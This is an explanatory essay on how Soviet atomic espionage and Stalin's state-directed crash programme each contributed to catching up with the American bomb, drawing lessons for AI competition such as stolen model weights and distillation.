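# Espionage and state direction in technological catch-up, and what they suggest about AI competition

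## What spying and state direction can each contribute

Technological catch-up happens when a less advanced programme reaches a capability that a leader already has. Governments trying to catch up quickly have relied on espionage, the secret collection of protected information by agents, insiders or computer intrusion. They have also relied on state direction, in which a government sets the goal, chooses the method and commands the resources.

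The best-known case is the Soviet atomic bomb. The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. During those four years Soviet scientists had both a stolen description of the American design and a crash programme backed by Stalin. The question of which mattered more has come back with artificial intelligence (AI), since a country that is behind could steal from the leader, have the state back its own laboratories, or do both.

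### Bombs and AI models in brief

An atomic bomb needs fissile material, which can sustain a chain reaction. The two main kinds are uranium-235 and plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium and behaves chemically just like the rest, so separating it takes enormous plants. Plutonium is made in nuclear reactors. To explode, the material must become supercritical, meaning that the chain reaction grows by itself. A gun design achieves this by shooting one piece of fissile material into another, and an implosion design by compressing a core with explosives. Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, discovered that reactor-made plutonium would start reacting too early in a gun, so in July 1944 it had to drop its plutonium gun and rely on implosion.

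An AI model consists largely of its weights, a very long list of numbers that developers produce by training the model on data. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model. Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for training models better or more cheaply. Compute is the processing power needed to train and run a model. In distillation, a follower collects a stronger model's outputs and trains its own model on them, which does not require having the stronger model's weights.

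The parallel between AI and atomic bombs is loose. Compute is somewhat like fissile material, because making it takes factories and no intruder can download it, and algorithmic secrets resemble a bomb design. Stolen weights have no good counterpart, because they are a finished product that a thief can copy at will, though the thief doesn't learn from them how to train the next model.

### What a follower can take from a leader

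A follower can gain four things from a leader: proof that a technology can work, a choice of technical approach, detailed designs, and working skill. Spies can supply some of these well and others only poorly.

Proof that a technology is possible is the easiest knowledge for a follower to get. Donald MacKenzie, in his essay collection *Knowing Machines*, compares it to seeing an older sibling ride a bicycle. Watching doesn't teach the younger child to balance, but it makes the child less likely to conclude, after a few falls, that riding is impossible. By MacKenzie's account, the French, German and Soviet governments doubted until 1945 that an atomic bomb was feasible enough to justify spending on the American scale. The bombing of Hiroshima removed that doubt, and it was public. Espionage can supply such proof only while the leader's success is still secret.

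The choice of route is almost as easy to pass on. The Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme, had pursued two fissile materials, uranium-235 and plutonium, and two bomb designs, because nobody knew which would work. In August 1945 the American government published an official history, the Smyth Report, which disclosed that the project had produced both materials. Later programmes could save a great deal by concentrating on one material and one design. MacKenzie judges that confidence in putting plutonium first considerably helped the early Soviet project. A spy can pass on this kind of information in a sentence or two, but so can a newspaper, so it is easy to credit espionage with things that the leader made public.

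Spies do best at obtaining detailed designs. These are explicit knowledge, which Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, borrowing from MacKenzie and his co-author Graham Spinardi, defines as information that people can put into words or symbols and can therefore store, copy and transfer impersonally. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for the Soviet Union, handed over a diagram and description of the implosion bomb. Soviet designers were already working on their own design, but they chose to copy the American one because copying was safer.

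Much working skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and documents do not fully convey. The chemist Michael Polanyi, who introduced the idea, summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell" (quoted in Michael Dennis, *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*).

The clearest example comes from a physics laboratory whose work was not secret. A group at Moscow State University reported that sapphire crystals, once set vibrating, went on vibrating for an extraordinarily long time. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) describes how laboratories at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to repeat the measurement. For about twenty years, nobody outside Moscow got past roughly an eighth of the best Russian figure. In the summer of 1999 a Moscow scientist made a second visit to the Glasgow laboratory, and after a week of work the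 team had its first comparable result. The Glasgow physicists learned partly from his patience, as he would vary the set-up by tiny amounts for days before believing a poor reading. He also hung the crystal from a very short thread. A diagram in a Russian publication had shown the short thread, but a reader could easily assume the diagram was only schematic. Collins attributes at least some of the delay, but not all of it, to missing tacit knowledge. Western scientists had also wondered whether the Russians had better crystals.

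*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that the same thing happened with bombs, and that if designers stopped work for long enough, their successors would have to reinvent much of the craft. The Soviet team took four years to build a bomb after receiving Fuchs's material, slightly longer than the original American project. Its leader, Yuli Khariton, later said his people still had to do all the same calculations and experiments. He was defending his team's reputation, so his claim is somewhat less reliable, but other cases support it. American officials have said that China gave Pakistan a detailed, tested bomb design, and Pakistan still took several years to master implosion.

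Staff at Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, had access to all the documents from Los Alamos, which is more than any spy could hope for, yet their first two tests, in 1953, both failed. Livermore had deliberately tried something new instead of copying Los Alamos, so these failures are weak evidence of how hard copying is, although Dennis attributes them to missing skill. MacKenzie concedes that the first tests of the foreign programmes all seem to have succeeded. At most, the record supports the claim that missing skill makes catching up slower and more expensive. Dennis agrees, and calls the lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower" rather than a show stopper.

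People take their skills with them when they move. When the physicist Merle Tuve wanted a cyclotron (an early particle accelerator) in the 1930s, he hired a graduate of the Berkeley laboratory that had invented it, even though Berkeley had published many papers on the machine. A spy service that recruits an experienced engineer to move and work for the follower may therefore gain skills that stolen documents can't convey.

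### Absorptive capacity and the advantages of backwardness

How much a follower gains from spying or state direction depends on what it already knows. Cohen and Levinthal (1990) named this idea in *Absorptive Capacity*. They used the term for a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside information, assimilate it and apply it, which depends mostly on prior related knowledge. As one illustration, they cite a study in which students who had already learned Pascal learned another programming language, LISP, much more effectively than beginners did.

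The same goes for countries, which differ greatly. The Soviet Union of 1945 had strong nuclear physicists. Decades later, A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer turned smuggler, apparently offered Libya a complete system for producing nuclear weapons. Dennis finds it entirely unclear who in Libya could have used it. Cohen and Levinthal also report that firms doing their own research make better use of information from outside. If that carries over to states, a government that pays for physics institutes also makes whatever its spies bring home more useful.

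Still, being behind has benefits, which economists call the advantages of backwardness. In *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective*, the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron (1962) attacked the assumption that poor countries industrialise by retracing the steps of rich ones. He argued that backwardness itself changes the path, including how fast industry grows. A latecomer can adopt the newest technology without having to invent it. It also finds substitutes for things that the pioneers had and it lacks, and Fishlow (2003) notes in *Review of Gerschenkron 1962* that state intervention can be one of those substitutes.

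*Not Backward* (Lychakov, Saprykin and Vanteeva, 2020) compares output per worker in Russian and British manufacturing around 1908. Russia as a whole reached 81.9 per cent of the British level, and most of its industries trailed Britain's. But the metal industry of the south, which had grown up under the state's industrialisation drive of the 1890s, performed on a par with Britain's. That fits Gerschenkron's account well, although foreign investors had also built several large modern works there, so the result can't be credited to the state alone.

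A follower's advantage shrinks as it catches up, because less remains to borrow. *Technology and Economic Development* (Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson, 2026) builds a growth model on Gerschenkron's idea. In the model, every country ends up growing at the same rate as the leader, but weak absorptive capacity leaves some permanently further behind. Scholars disagree about how much of the advantage remains when the technology is as complex as a modern weapon.

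### What state direction supplies

Somebody with authority has to decide to start, and that can take years. The United States is the best illustration, since it had no other country to follow. American physicists confirmed nuclear fission almost as soon as they heard of it, but the armed services showed little interest in a weapon, and a government committee on uranium accomplished little. Dennis dates the real work from June 1940, when the science administrator Vannevar Bush took charge. Bush put the question to three successive committees of the National Academy of Sciences, and went to President Roosevelt only after the third reported that a bomb was possible within a reasonable time. Roosevelt gave initial approval in October 1941. At about the same time, Germany decided against a comparable project. After Hiroshima, Stalin had far less reason to doubt that a bomb would work, so part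 of the Soviet Union's apparent decisiveness came from going second.

Once a state has decided to pursue a technology, it can give the work priority, money, labour, materials and coordination. Priority matters most where everything is scarce, because a ruler can quickly decide whether a reactor or a tractor factory gets the steel that both need. *Tech-Politik*, a 2019 brief from the Washington research institute CSIS, lists the ability to mobilise capital and mass forced labour among the main strengths of the Soviet system. The Soviet government could also order experts to move across the country and take funds from other parts of the economy at the expense of consumers. China's bomb programme trained tens of thousands of peasants to prospect for and refine uranium.

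Coordination is easy to underrate, as the physicists of the Manhattan Project did. The first plan for Los Alamos made room for 38 scientists and assistants. Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, partly because it had taken on the purification of plutonium, but mostly because practical jobs that had looked simple turned out to be hard. A follower can learn about such jobs in advance from stolen documents, but still has to find the people to do them.

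The same concentration of authority makes mistakes more damaging. CSIS gives the example of Soviet computing, where the state decided in the 1960s to clone IBM's 360 computer and shifted the whole field from broad research to copying.

### Why the two savings cannot simply be added

Suppose a bomb project has three tasks, with durations invented for illustration. Design takes 3 years and producing the fissile material takes 4, and different people can do these at the same time. Assembly takes 1 year and can't start until both are done, so the project takes 5 years. Planners call the chain of tasks that determines a project's earliest finishing date the critical path. Here it consists of producing the fissile material and then assembly, so design could take a year longer without delaying the bomb.

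Now let spies steal the design, which cuts that task to 1 year, and let state direction cut the material task to 2.5 years.

| Invented case | Design | Material | Assembly | Total | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Stolen design only | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| State direction only | 3 | 2.5 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 2.5 | 1 | 3.5 | 1.5 |

The theft alone saves no time, because the designers finish earlier and then wait for the material. Once state direction has sped up production of the material, design becomes the slower task, and the theft saves half a year.

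How much time the spies saved depends on whether the project also had state direction. Removing them from the project that had both delays it by half a year, but adding them to the project that had neither saves no time. State direction saves a year and a half by the first method and one year by the second. The savings therefore sum to 2 years if each factor is removed in turn and to 1 year if each is added in turn, while the project actually saved 1.5 years, so there is no single correct way to divide the credit. A historian who asks how long the Soviet project would have taken without spies is removing the spies and leaving state direction in place. Asking how much time spies would have saved without state direction would give a different number.

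The result also depends on which task is slower to begin with. If design took 4 years and material 3, the same cuts would give the opposite result, with theft alone saving a year and state direction alone saving nothing. In real projects, each can shorten both tasks, since knowing which route works can also speed up the material task, and the state can assign more people to design.

*Anatomy of a Project to Produce a First Nuclear Weapon* (Harney, Brown and colleagues, 2006) models a small covert programme in realistic detail, as a network of about 200 tasks. Planners in the model can speed up a task by spending more on it, down to some minimum time. Doubling every resource cut the project from 338 weeks to 260, a saving of less than a quarter. Giving the programme its fissile material outright still left 208 weeks of work. These estimates are for an imaginary modern state and do not apply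 directly to Stalin's programme, but they suggest that removing even the worst bottleneck leaves plenty of others.

The historical record has the same problem. Every country that followed the United States had to produce its own fissile material while designing its bomb, so, as MacKenzie points out, nobody can say how long the design work alone would have taken. The four years between the American and Soviet tests are consistent with Fuchs having saved the Soviet Union a great deal of time or hardly any.

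## What Soviet spies passed on about the atomic bomb

Judging how much time the spies saved requires knowing what they handed over. For decades the public knew this mainly from confessions and trials, which covered only the spies who got caught. In the 1990s historians gained better evidence from decoded telegrams, notes from Soviet intelligence files, and wartime documents that Russia released.

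### The evidence and its gaps

Venona was an American codebreaking project that read wartime telegrams between Moscow and Soviet intelligence officers abroad. It made its first breakthrough in 1946, and the United States kept it secret until 1995. The telegrams are strong evidence about who was spying, because the officers never expected outsiders to read them, but weaker evidence about what the spies delivered. Haynes and Klehr (2009), in *Alexander Vassiliev's Notebooks*, point out that the codebreakers could read only a few thousand of the hundreds of thousands of telegrams, and often only in part. Even the telegrams they read in full tend to be terse.

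Notes by Alexander Vassiliev, a journalist and former officer of the KGB (the Soviet security service, which went by other names in the 1940s), provide more detail. From 1994 to 1996 he read the agency's files for a book project that Russian intelligence had approved. He could not photocopy anything, so he copied and summarised documents by hand, filling 1,115 pages. His notes cover the first volume of the file on the Western bomb project, which the KGB code-named Enormous, up to the end of 1945.

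Outside researchers can't compare Vassiliev's notes with the originals, which remain closed. Haynes and Klehr still consider the notes genuine, because they contain the plain text of passages that Venona had failed to decipher, and the people Vassiliev identifies fit the biographical details in the telegrams. The two historians wrote a book with him, so they have a stake in whether the notes are genuine, but anyone can repeat those comparisons.

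Vassiliev mostly recorded meetings, cover names, page counts and officers' verdicts, and hardly any technical content. He also saw only KGB files. Soviet military intelligence, the GRU, ran its own atomic spies. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *John Earl Haynes's Interview* (2017), Haynes says historians know almost nothing about the GRU's operations.

The third kind of evidence is a set of wartime documents that Russia's foreign intelligence service released in 1992. Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Soviet Atomic Espionage During World War II* (1998) suggests that the service wanted to repair its reputation after the failed coup of August 1991. Two of the documents described the American implosion bomb in such detail that Yuli Khariton, who had led the Soviet design team, objected to their publication, and officials ordered the journal issue recalled. These documents come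 closest to showing what information Soviet designers had, though they were selected by an agency eager for credit. Like the telegrams and Vassiliev's notes, they cannot show how many months a given document saved.

### The spies and the first reports

Haynes, Klehr and Vassiliev estimate in *Spies* that about 10,000 pages of technical material reached the Soviet Union. The table lists the spies most relevant here.

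| Spy | Workplace | Main material |
|---|---|---|
| John Cairncross | British minister's office | Early British reports |
| Bertel Broda | Cambridge laboratory | Reactor design, American reports |
| Klaus Fuchs | Britain, New York, Los Alamos | Isotope separation, implosion design |
| Theodore Hall | Los Alamos | Implosion design |
| David Greenglass | Los Alamos workshop | Drawings, bomb description, a component |
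| Oscar Seborer | Oak Ridge, Los Alamos | Unknown, perhaps firing circuits |
| Alan Nunn May | Canadian reactor project | Reactor data, uranium sample |
| Russell McNutt | Engineering firm in New York | Drawings of a separation plant |
| George Koval | Oak Ridge and Ohio | Largely unknown |

Moscow first heard about a British and American bomb in September 1941. OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project*, a US Energy Department history, names Cairncross as the likely source. He was private secretary to Lord Hankey, a British official who knew of discussions of the MAUD Report, which had found a uranium bomb feasible. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets*, Cairncross insisted until his death in 1995 that he had given Moscow only "relatively innocuous" information.

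KGB records contradict him. Vassiliev copied an August 1945 report by Pavel Fitin, the head of Soviet foreign intelligence, into *Yellow Notebook No.1*. Fitin credited Cairncross with the first secret documents, received at the end of 1941, and wrote that they were the starting point for organising Soviet atomic work. Fitin was writing to his superior and had reason to overstate his agency's role. The Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov had also become suspicious, without help from spies, because British and American physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He wrote to Stalin about it in April 1942.

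Britain remained a better source than the United States for most of the war, because the Allies shared research and American reports ended up in British libraries. Broda worked at a Cambridge laboratory that received them. When a colleague left for Canada in 1944 and lent him the key to the library that held the reports, the KGB copied the key for him. In November 1944 KGB planners complained that most of their information on the American project still came from London, and that the New York station had recruited only one agent for the work. Stalin was partly to blame, because by Haynes's account his purges had left the station with a single experienced officer by early 1941.

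### The bomb design

Fuchs gave the Soviets more information than any other spy. A German communist who had fled to Britain, he began passing on British research in 1941. He moved to New York with a group of British scientists in late 1943 and to Los Alamos in August 1944. *Oscar Seborer* (Carr, 2020) explains that Fuchs could attend meetings across the laboratory's divisions because he belonged to the scientific staff. Hardly any other senior researcher knew both how the bomb worked and how the factories made its material. In June 1945 Fuchs gave his courier, the chemist Harry Gold, a large batch of papers that included the bomb's design, and told him to expect a test around 10 July.

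Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist at Los Alamos, went looking for a Soviet contact while home on leave in New York in October 1944. He first tried a Soviet film distributor, whose director referred him to a journalist who turned out to have KGB contacts. Hall told the journalist that the Soviet Union should not have to face blackmail at a peace conference, and handed over a written report. OSTI describes his material as less detailed than Fuchs's, but important as a supplement and confirmation.

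David Greenglass, an Army machinist, made models of parts for the implosion bomb. His brother-in-law Julius Rosenberg, who ran a large industrial spy ring, arranged his recruitment. Vassiliev's list of the material Greenglass supplied includes a plan of the site, a 22-page description of the bomb, and 33 pages on preparing a uranium bomb. The KGB rated those 33 pages highly valuable. In 1948, Moscow concluded that Greenglass had too little education to become a useful independent source, even if he could get his old job back.

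An intelligence service with one source can't easily tell whether he is mistaken, boasting or working for the other side. The KGB had three sources at Los Alamos, and according to OSTI none of them knew about the other two. In July 1945 the New York station sent Moscow technical details of the bomb from all three and reported that their accounts mostly overlapped.

The agreement between Fuchs and Hall mattered most, because both were physicists, while Greenglass knew only parts of the device. It made it much less likely that the Americans were planting false information. This was important to the leaders of the Soviet project, who had reason to fear execution if their first test failed, according to the historians Michael Gordin and David Holloway. The American test in New Mexico and the bombing of Nagasaki proved that the bomb would explode, which the matching reports alone could not do.

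Oscar Seborer's role came out only in 2019, when Klehr and Haynes, in *Project SOLO and the Seborers*, pieced it together from FBI files. Seborer was an Army technician who worked at Oak Ridge, the uranium separation site in Tennessee, and then at Los Alamos. His handler later told a friend, who was secretly an FBI informant, that Seborer had handed over "the formula for the 'A' bomb". But a 1947 KGB message describes his group of agents as hardly used. Klehr and Haynes suggest that he may have passed information to the GRU before the KGB took over the group. The Soviet Union did give him a medal in 1964.

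After *The New York Times* reported in 2020 that Seborer had played a crucial role, Carr went through the laboratory's records and disagreed. Seborer's group worked on the electronics that set off the bomb's explosives. He would have known little about the physics of the weapon and nothing about producing plutonium. Carr concludes that Seborer was probably about as valuable as Greenglass and merely supplemented what Fuchs gave. That seems right on present evidence, though nobody has found a record of what Seborer passed on.

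The stolen design also suited what the Soviet Union could make. The Western Allies had tried to buy up the world's high-grade uranium ore. Gordin argues that the poorer ore left to the Soviets was good enough for making plutonium in reactors, but that separating enough uranium-235 from it would have been slower and more expensive. Compression also reduces the amount of fissile material a bomb needs.

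A country with poor ore therefore had good reason to choose plutonium, provided it could master implosion, since plutonium would not work in the simpler gun design. Fuchs and Hall helped the Soviets with implosion. Their theft may have shortened the wait for fissile material as well as the design work, because it let the Soviets use plutonium, the more accessible material, with more confidence. It also weakened the Western attempt to hold back other countries by controlling ore.

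### Isotope separation, reactors and samples

Most of the Manhattan Project's effort went into making fissile material, and the spies reported on that too. Before moving to Los Alamos, Fuchs worked in New York on gaseous diffusion, which separates uranium-235 by passing a uranium gas through porous barriers. He developed the theory for controlling the huge American plant, and at one meeting in March 1944 he handed over 50 pages. In a decoded telegram of 10 April 1945, quoted in *A review of Atomic the First War of Physics*, Moscow rated his later information "of great value". That information included the first material the New York station had sent on separating uranium with electromagnets.

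Russell McNutt worked for Kellex, the firm designing the diffusion plant. He gave the KGB an assembly blueprint for one section in February 1944, and a plan of the equipment in one building, with four pages of blueprints, in May 1945. In between, for two months that spring, he had only routine calculations for water supply and ventilation. The KGB pressed him to take a job at Oak Ridge and offered to make up any lost income, but he had put $20,000 into a summer hotel near New York and refused to move.

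George Koval worked at Oak Ridge. He was born in America, moved to the Soviet Union with his parents, and trained as an engineer in Moscow, where the GRU recruited him. After he returned to the United States, the Army drafted him and, by luck, assigned him to radiation safety on the bomb project. That job would have taken him around the plants, but the GRU's files remain closed, so it is not publicly known how much he reported.

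The KGB lacked practical engineering knowledge. In 1943 the physicist Boris Podolsky, who had co-written a famous paper with Einstein, gave Soviet officials a memorandum on gaseous diffusion and asked for a post in the Soviet Union. According to Haynes, the KGB turned him down because the country already had plenty of good theorists and wanted people who could turn theory into a working bomb. Haynes thinks the main gain from espionage was learning which of the many American methods had worked, and at what cost. That knowledge was a real saving, but McNutt's few blueprints were far from enough to build a working plant.

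In March 1944 Broda supplied an American reactor design, which he told his handlers was exceptionally valuable and contained everything needed to build a reactor. Alan Nunn May, a British physicist on the Canadian reactor project, visited the American reactor laboratory in Chicago several times and passed on what he had learned in February 1945. Much less is known about spying at Hanford, the site in Washington state that produced the American plutonium. OSTI mentions a physicist, known only by the cover name Mar, who moved there in October 1943. Yet in the autumn of 1945 KGB planners listed Hanford as a target for new operations and admitted that they had done no atomic spying in the western United States since early 1944.

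The spies also delivered a few physical samples. Nunn May provided a tiny amount of uranium-235, enough for laboratory measurements but far too little for a weapon. Greenglass gave the Soviets part of the bomb's triggering mechanism and, in 1948, a sample of uranium-238, the common kind. According to a KGB report, he had also kept some plutonium in a lead box until Rosenberg told him to throw it in the river.

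### How Soviet scientists used and checked the material

Igor Kurchatov, the physicist in charge of the Soviet project, was the main reader of the stolen papers. He wrote to a senior official that they made it possible "to bypass many very labor-intensive phases of working out the problem". Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a summary of Holloway's history of the project, reports that Kurchatov could not tell his colleagues that the papers existed. So he proposed promising lines of research and suggested ideas in meetings and seminars, and the physicists then did the research themselves.

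His political superiors trusted the reports less than he did. Lavrentii Beria, Stalin's security chief, suspected that the Americans had planted them to trick the Soviet Union into spending vast sums on a hopeless project. A KGB officer later said this was why the leadership felt no urgency before Hiroshima, even though Fuchs had told them when to expect the American test.

Much of the material went unused at first. In the autumn of 1945 KGB planners wrote that Kurchatov's laboratory held up to 3,000 pages from their agency alone and had "barely" used them. They asked Beria to have the papers organised, translated and stripped of clues to their origin. Officers competing for credit may have exaggerated the neglect, and Kurchatov had clearly read some of the papers with care. But if a large share of the pages went unread until the crash programme began, the page count is a poor measure of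 how much they helped the Soviet project.

Poor copying could garble even an honest report. Moscow complained in 1944 that New York was retyping Fuchs's papers with glaring errors, apparently because the typist barely knew English. In 1945 Hall's friend Saville Sax copied Hall's notes onto a newspaper, using milk as invisible ink, and burned the original. The officer who developed the copy could not read some words.

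Soviet teams had reason to recalculate and test what they received, because the figures might be false or garbled and most of the physicists did not know that anyone had already worked out the answer. Khariton's insistence that his people had to repeat all the calculations is broadly consistent with Kurchatov's letter, which seems to suggest that the spies helped a lot. Khariton's team could repeat the work on a design that had succeeded and skip the work on designs that had failed.

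Khariton wrote after the Cold War that the whole Soviet people should be deeply grateful to Fuchs. His tribute deserves some weight because he also defended the team's independence. Mark Kramer, who directs Cold War studies at Harvard, says in The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* that espionage helped the Soviet scientists far more than they were willing to acknowledge. Holloway stresses that they could use the information because their own research from 1939 to 1941 had already taken them a long way towards a chain reaction.

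The scientists could also ask some questions, which made a spy more useful than a stolen document. In its April 1945 telegram praising Fuchs's material, Moscow also asked for more details about fission, and Gold gave Fuchs a list of questions when they met in June. But Fuchs could leave the laboratory only one day a month, and after a meeting in February he asked not to meet again until June. A Soviet engineer with a problem could not expect an answer for months, if one came at all, so the exchange did little to pass on practical skill.

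### What the Smyth Report added

Days after Hiroshima, the Americans themselves released the Smyth Report, an official history that left out the bomb design but described the project's scale and main methods. Gordin writes that the Soviets used it as a general guide to isotope separation, a checklist of problems to solve, and a textbook for the thousands of engineers and workers drafted into the project.

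Stolen papers could not easily serve that last purpose, because Kurchatov had to hide them even from close colleagues, whereas any engineer could read a published book. But the spies could fill in what the Smyth Report omitted, especially how the implosion bomb worked. According to Gordin, Stalin chose to copy the American path as closely as possible because he thought it the fastest and most reliable, and both the public and the secret material were useful for that.

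Officials had published the report partly because they believed that citizens of a democracy should know about such a weapon. According to the historian Alex Wellerstein, they also expected the Soviets to find out most of its contents anyway, and they wanted to make clear what former employees could and could not discuss. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, feared many uncontrolled leaks without clear limits. He did not know that spies had already given the Soviets information beyond those limits.

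### Why American counterintelligence missed the spies

American security officers did catch some suspected spies. After FBI agents saw Clarence Hiskey, a chemist at the Chicago laboratory, meeting a GRU officer, the Army activated his reserve commission and posted him to rural Canada for the rest of the war. Joseph Weinberg, a Berkeley physicist, offered notes to a Communist Party organiser whose house the FBI had bugged, and lost his place on the project. As Haynes explains, counterintelligence officers cared more about stopping leaks than winning court cases, so they removed suspects without waiting for proof.

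They were mainly looking for Germans, however. Haynes told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that Soviet espionage ranked fourth among their concerns, behind German, Japanese and Italian. No known German agent got into the project. The Army and the FBI also kept secrets from each other. The FBI took a couple of years to work out that the Manhattan Project existed, because the Army hadn't told it. Once, surveillance teams from both services unknowingly followed the same chemist and ran into each other at a restaurant door.

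The most damaging spies also gave security officers little to notice. Britain had cleared Fuchs before he arrived with its delegation, and Harvard professors had recommended Hall. Most of the spies volunteered out of conviction, so the FBI often had no recruiter to follow. The project was too short of scientists to turn away everyone with a left-wing past. OSTI concludes that nobody could realistically have kept every Soviet spy out.

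That is probably true of spies in general, but individual cases depended on luck. In early 1945 Hall hinted at what he was doing to his roommate, a physicist. The roommate was frightened and moved out two weeks later, but apparently told no one. If he had reported Hall, Moscow could have lost its second account of the implosion bomb.

American agents detained one of the KGB's sources for three days in October 1945, and later that month the KGB suspended meetings with Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass. By 1947 none of its known sources still worked at Los Alamos. Fuchs returned to Britain in 1946 and kept supplying information from there, including some on the hydrogen bomb. American codebreakers identified him from a wartime telegram only in 1949, a few weeks after the Soviet test.

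## How the Soviet state organised the bomb project

For most of the war the Soviet Union had good intelligence on the Western bomb and a project of its own, but gave that project few people and little money. After Hiroshima it gave the project almost anything its leaders asked for. Comparing the two periods is the closest the Soviet case comes to an experiment on the effect of state support, though too much else changed at the same time to isolate that effect.

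### Before and after Hiroshima

Stalin ordered uranium research to resume on 28 September 1942, during the battle of Stalingrad. The following April Kurchatov got his own institute, Laboratory No. 2 in Moscow. *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (Shamberg, 2001), a history based mainly on Russian publications of the 1990s, reports that a year later the laboratory still had only 74 employees, 25 of them scientists. *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025) puts the laboratory's government funding for 1944 at 4 million roubles. Miners in the Pamirs were still sending uranium ore down mountain paths on donkeys and sometimes camels.

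By July 1943 Kurchatov had read 237 reports on the American work, and in September 1944 he spent a month reading another 3,000 pages. On 29 September he wrote to Beria that the Soviet position remained "completely unsatisfactory". Raw materials and isotope separation worried him most, and he complained that nobody was coordinating the organisations involved. That same day Beria told the security service to find out more about uranium work abroad, according to *Letter from Boris Merkulov (USSR People's Commissar for State Security)* (1944). In December Beria took over the project from the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, whose leadership had frustrated Kurchatov.

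The Soviet bomb project grew faster under Beria, but it was still small in the first half of 1945. In May of that year, he and Kurchatov asked Stalin for about 400 more people. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), the historian estimates that the whole Soviet effort employed roughly 1,000 people in early 1945, or perhaps fewer. By 1951 it employed more than 600,000.

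I think it is broadly right that stolen information achieved little until the state decided to use it, but other changes also helped the project after August 1945. The end of the war freed scientists, factories and railways. Hiroshima proved publicly that the bomb worked, so neither spies nor planners can take credit for that knowledge. The intelligence also improved, because Fuchs handed over the bomb design only in the summer of 1945. The Red Army now occupied eastern Germany, which turned out to have a great deal of uranium.

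Chernyshev (2025), a historical review by a scientist at the Russian weapons laboratory, argues that an earlier crash programme would hardly have produced a bomb sooner, because the country had no uranium to work with. Soviet mines produced only 2 tons of uranium in concentrates in 1944 and 7 tons in 1945. But output was low partly because uranium had been a low priority. In April 1945 the mines had just 565 workers, including builders, and prospectors had searched very little. With more effort they would surely have found more ore, although in 1943 this would have diverted resources from the war against Germany.

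The comparison also can't show what a crash programme would have achieved without spies, because after 1945 the Soviet Union had both.

### The Special Committee and the First Chief Directorate

On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin signed a decree creating a Special Committee, chaired by Beria, to run all atomic work. Its nine members included Georgy Malenkov, who ran the Communist Party's apparatus, and Nikolai Voznesensky, who headed the State Planning Committee. Only two were physicists, Kurchatov and Pyotr Kapitsa. By Shamberg's account, the committee could give binding orders to any ministry. Chernyshev says its decisions had no legal force until Stalin signed them into government decrees, which he usually did about a week later.

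The First Chief Directorate reported to the committee and was in effect a secret ministry for the atomic industry. Boris Vannikov, who had run munitions production during the war and knew which plants could make what, headed it. The directorate took over mines, factories and design institutes from other ministries. Outside officials needed special permission to interfere in its work or ask about it. Kurchatov had asked for this kind of unified leadership a year earlier.

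The August decree also put Beria in charge of all foreign intelligence on the bomb. In September the committee set up Bureau No. 2, under the intelligence general Pavel Sudoplatov, to translate and process incoming documents. The same committee then directed the factories and handled the stolen documents, which makes it even harder to treat espionage and state direction as separate causes.

Accounts differ on how much power the scientists had. Kovalchuk and colleagues, who work at the institute that grew out of Laboratory No. 2, quote Yevgeny Velikhov, a later head of the institute. In his reading of the committee's minutes, Kurchatov said what needed doing and Beria turned it into orders. But Kapitsa, who sat on the committee, complained to Stalin in November 1945 that Beria and his colleagues behaved like supermen and treated scientists as subordinates. He compared Beria to a conductor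 who waves the baton without understanding the score. Kapitsa wanted scientists attached to senior officials as a kind of commissar, and he had offered to teach Beria physics. He left the committee that December and lost his institute the following August.

Both accounts may be true. Kurchatov got his way on the big technical choices. He had authority over reactors, uranium enrichment and bomb design, which Holloway thinks gave him broader responsibilities than anyone in the Manhattan Project. But he kept that authority only as long as Beria and Stalin trusted him.

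Stalin met Kurchatov for an hour on 25 January 1946. Kurchatov wrote in his notes that Stalin told him to work "on a Russian scale" and not to look for cheap methods or polish anything, since all great inventions had been crude at first. Stalin also wanted scientists to have country houses and cars, and said the state could afford to let several thousand people live "better than very well". At the same meeting, someone questioned whether certain leading physicists were really working for the good of the country.

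### Workers, prisoners and money

Most people in the Soviet bomb project in 1951 worked in uranium mining, prospecting or construction, according to official figures cited by Holloway. About 200,000 people were mining uranium in Eastern Europe, mostly in East Germany, and over 100,000 more were prospecting and mining in the Soviet Union. Construction employed over 200,000. About 100,000 worked in the weapons laboratory, the enrichment plants, the plutonium works and similar places. In 1950 the CIA had guessed that the total might be as high as 460,000.

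Chernyshev gives a far lower number for 1951, 63,208 people, of whom 5,863 had higher education, presumably because he counts only the core staff. His figure is useful for judging how many trained people the project needed, while Holloway's gives a better idea of its burden on the economy. Both figures describe the project two years after the first test, when it had already grown a good deal.

Beria ran the interior ministry until early 1946 and oversaw it afterwards, so he could draw on the prison camps for labour. About 45,000 people, tens of thousands of them prisoners, built Combine No. 817, the plutonium complex in the Urals, in 1947 and 1948. Another 7,000 prisoners worked on the uranium enrichment plant at Verkhne-Neivinsk, where builders at first slept about 150 to a barracks and did nearly everything by hand. Most of the construction machinery arrived only in 1948 and 1949. If a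 prisoner there exceeded his daily quota by enough, that day counted as three days of his sentence.

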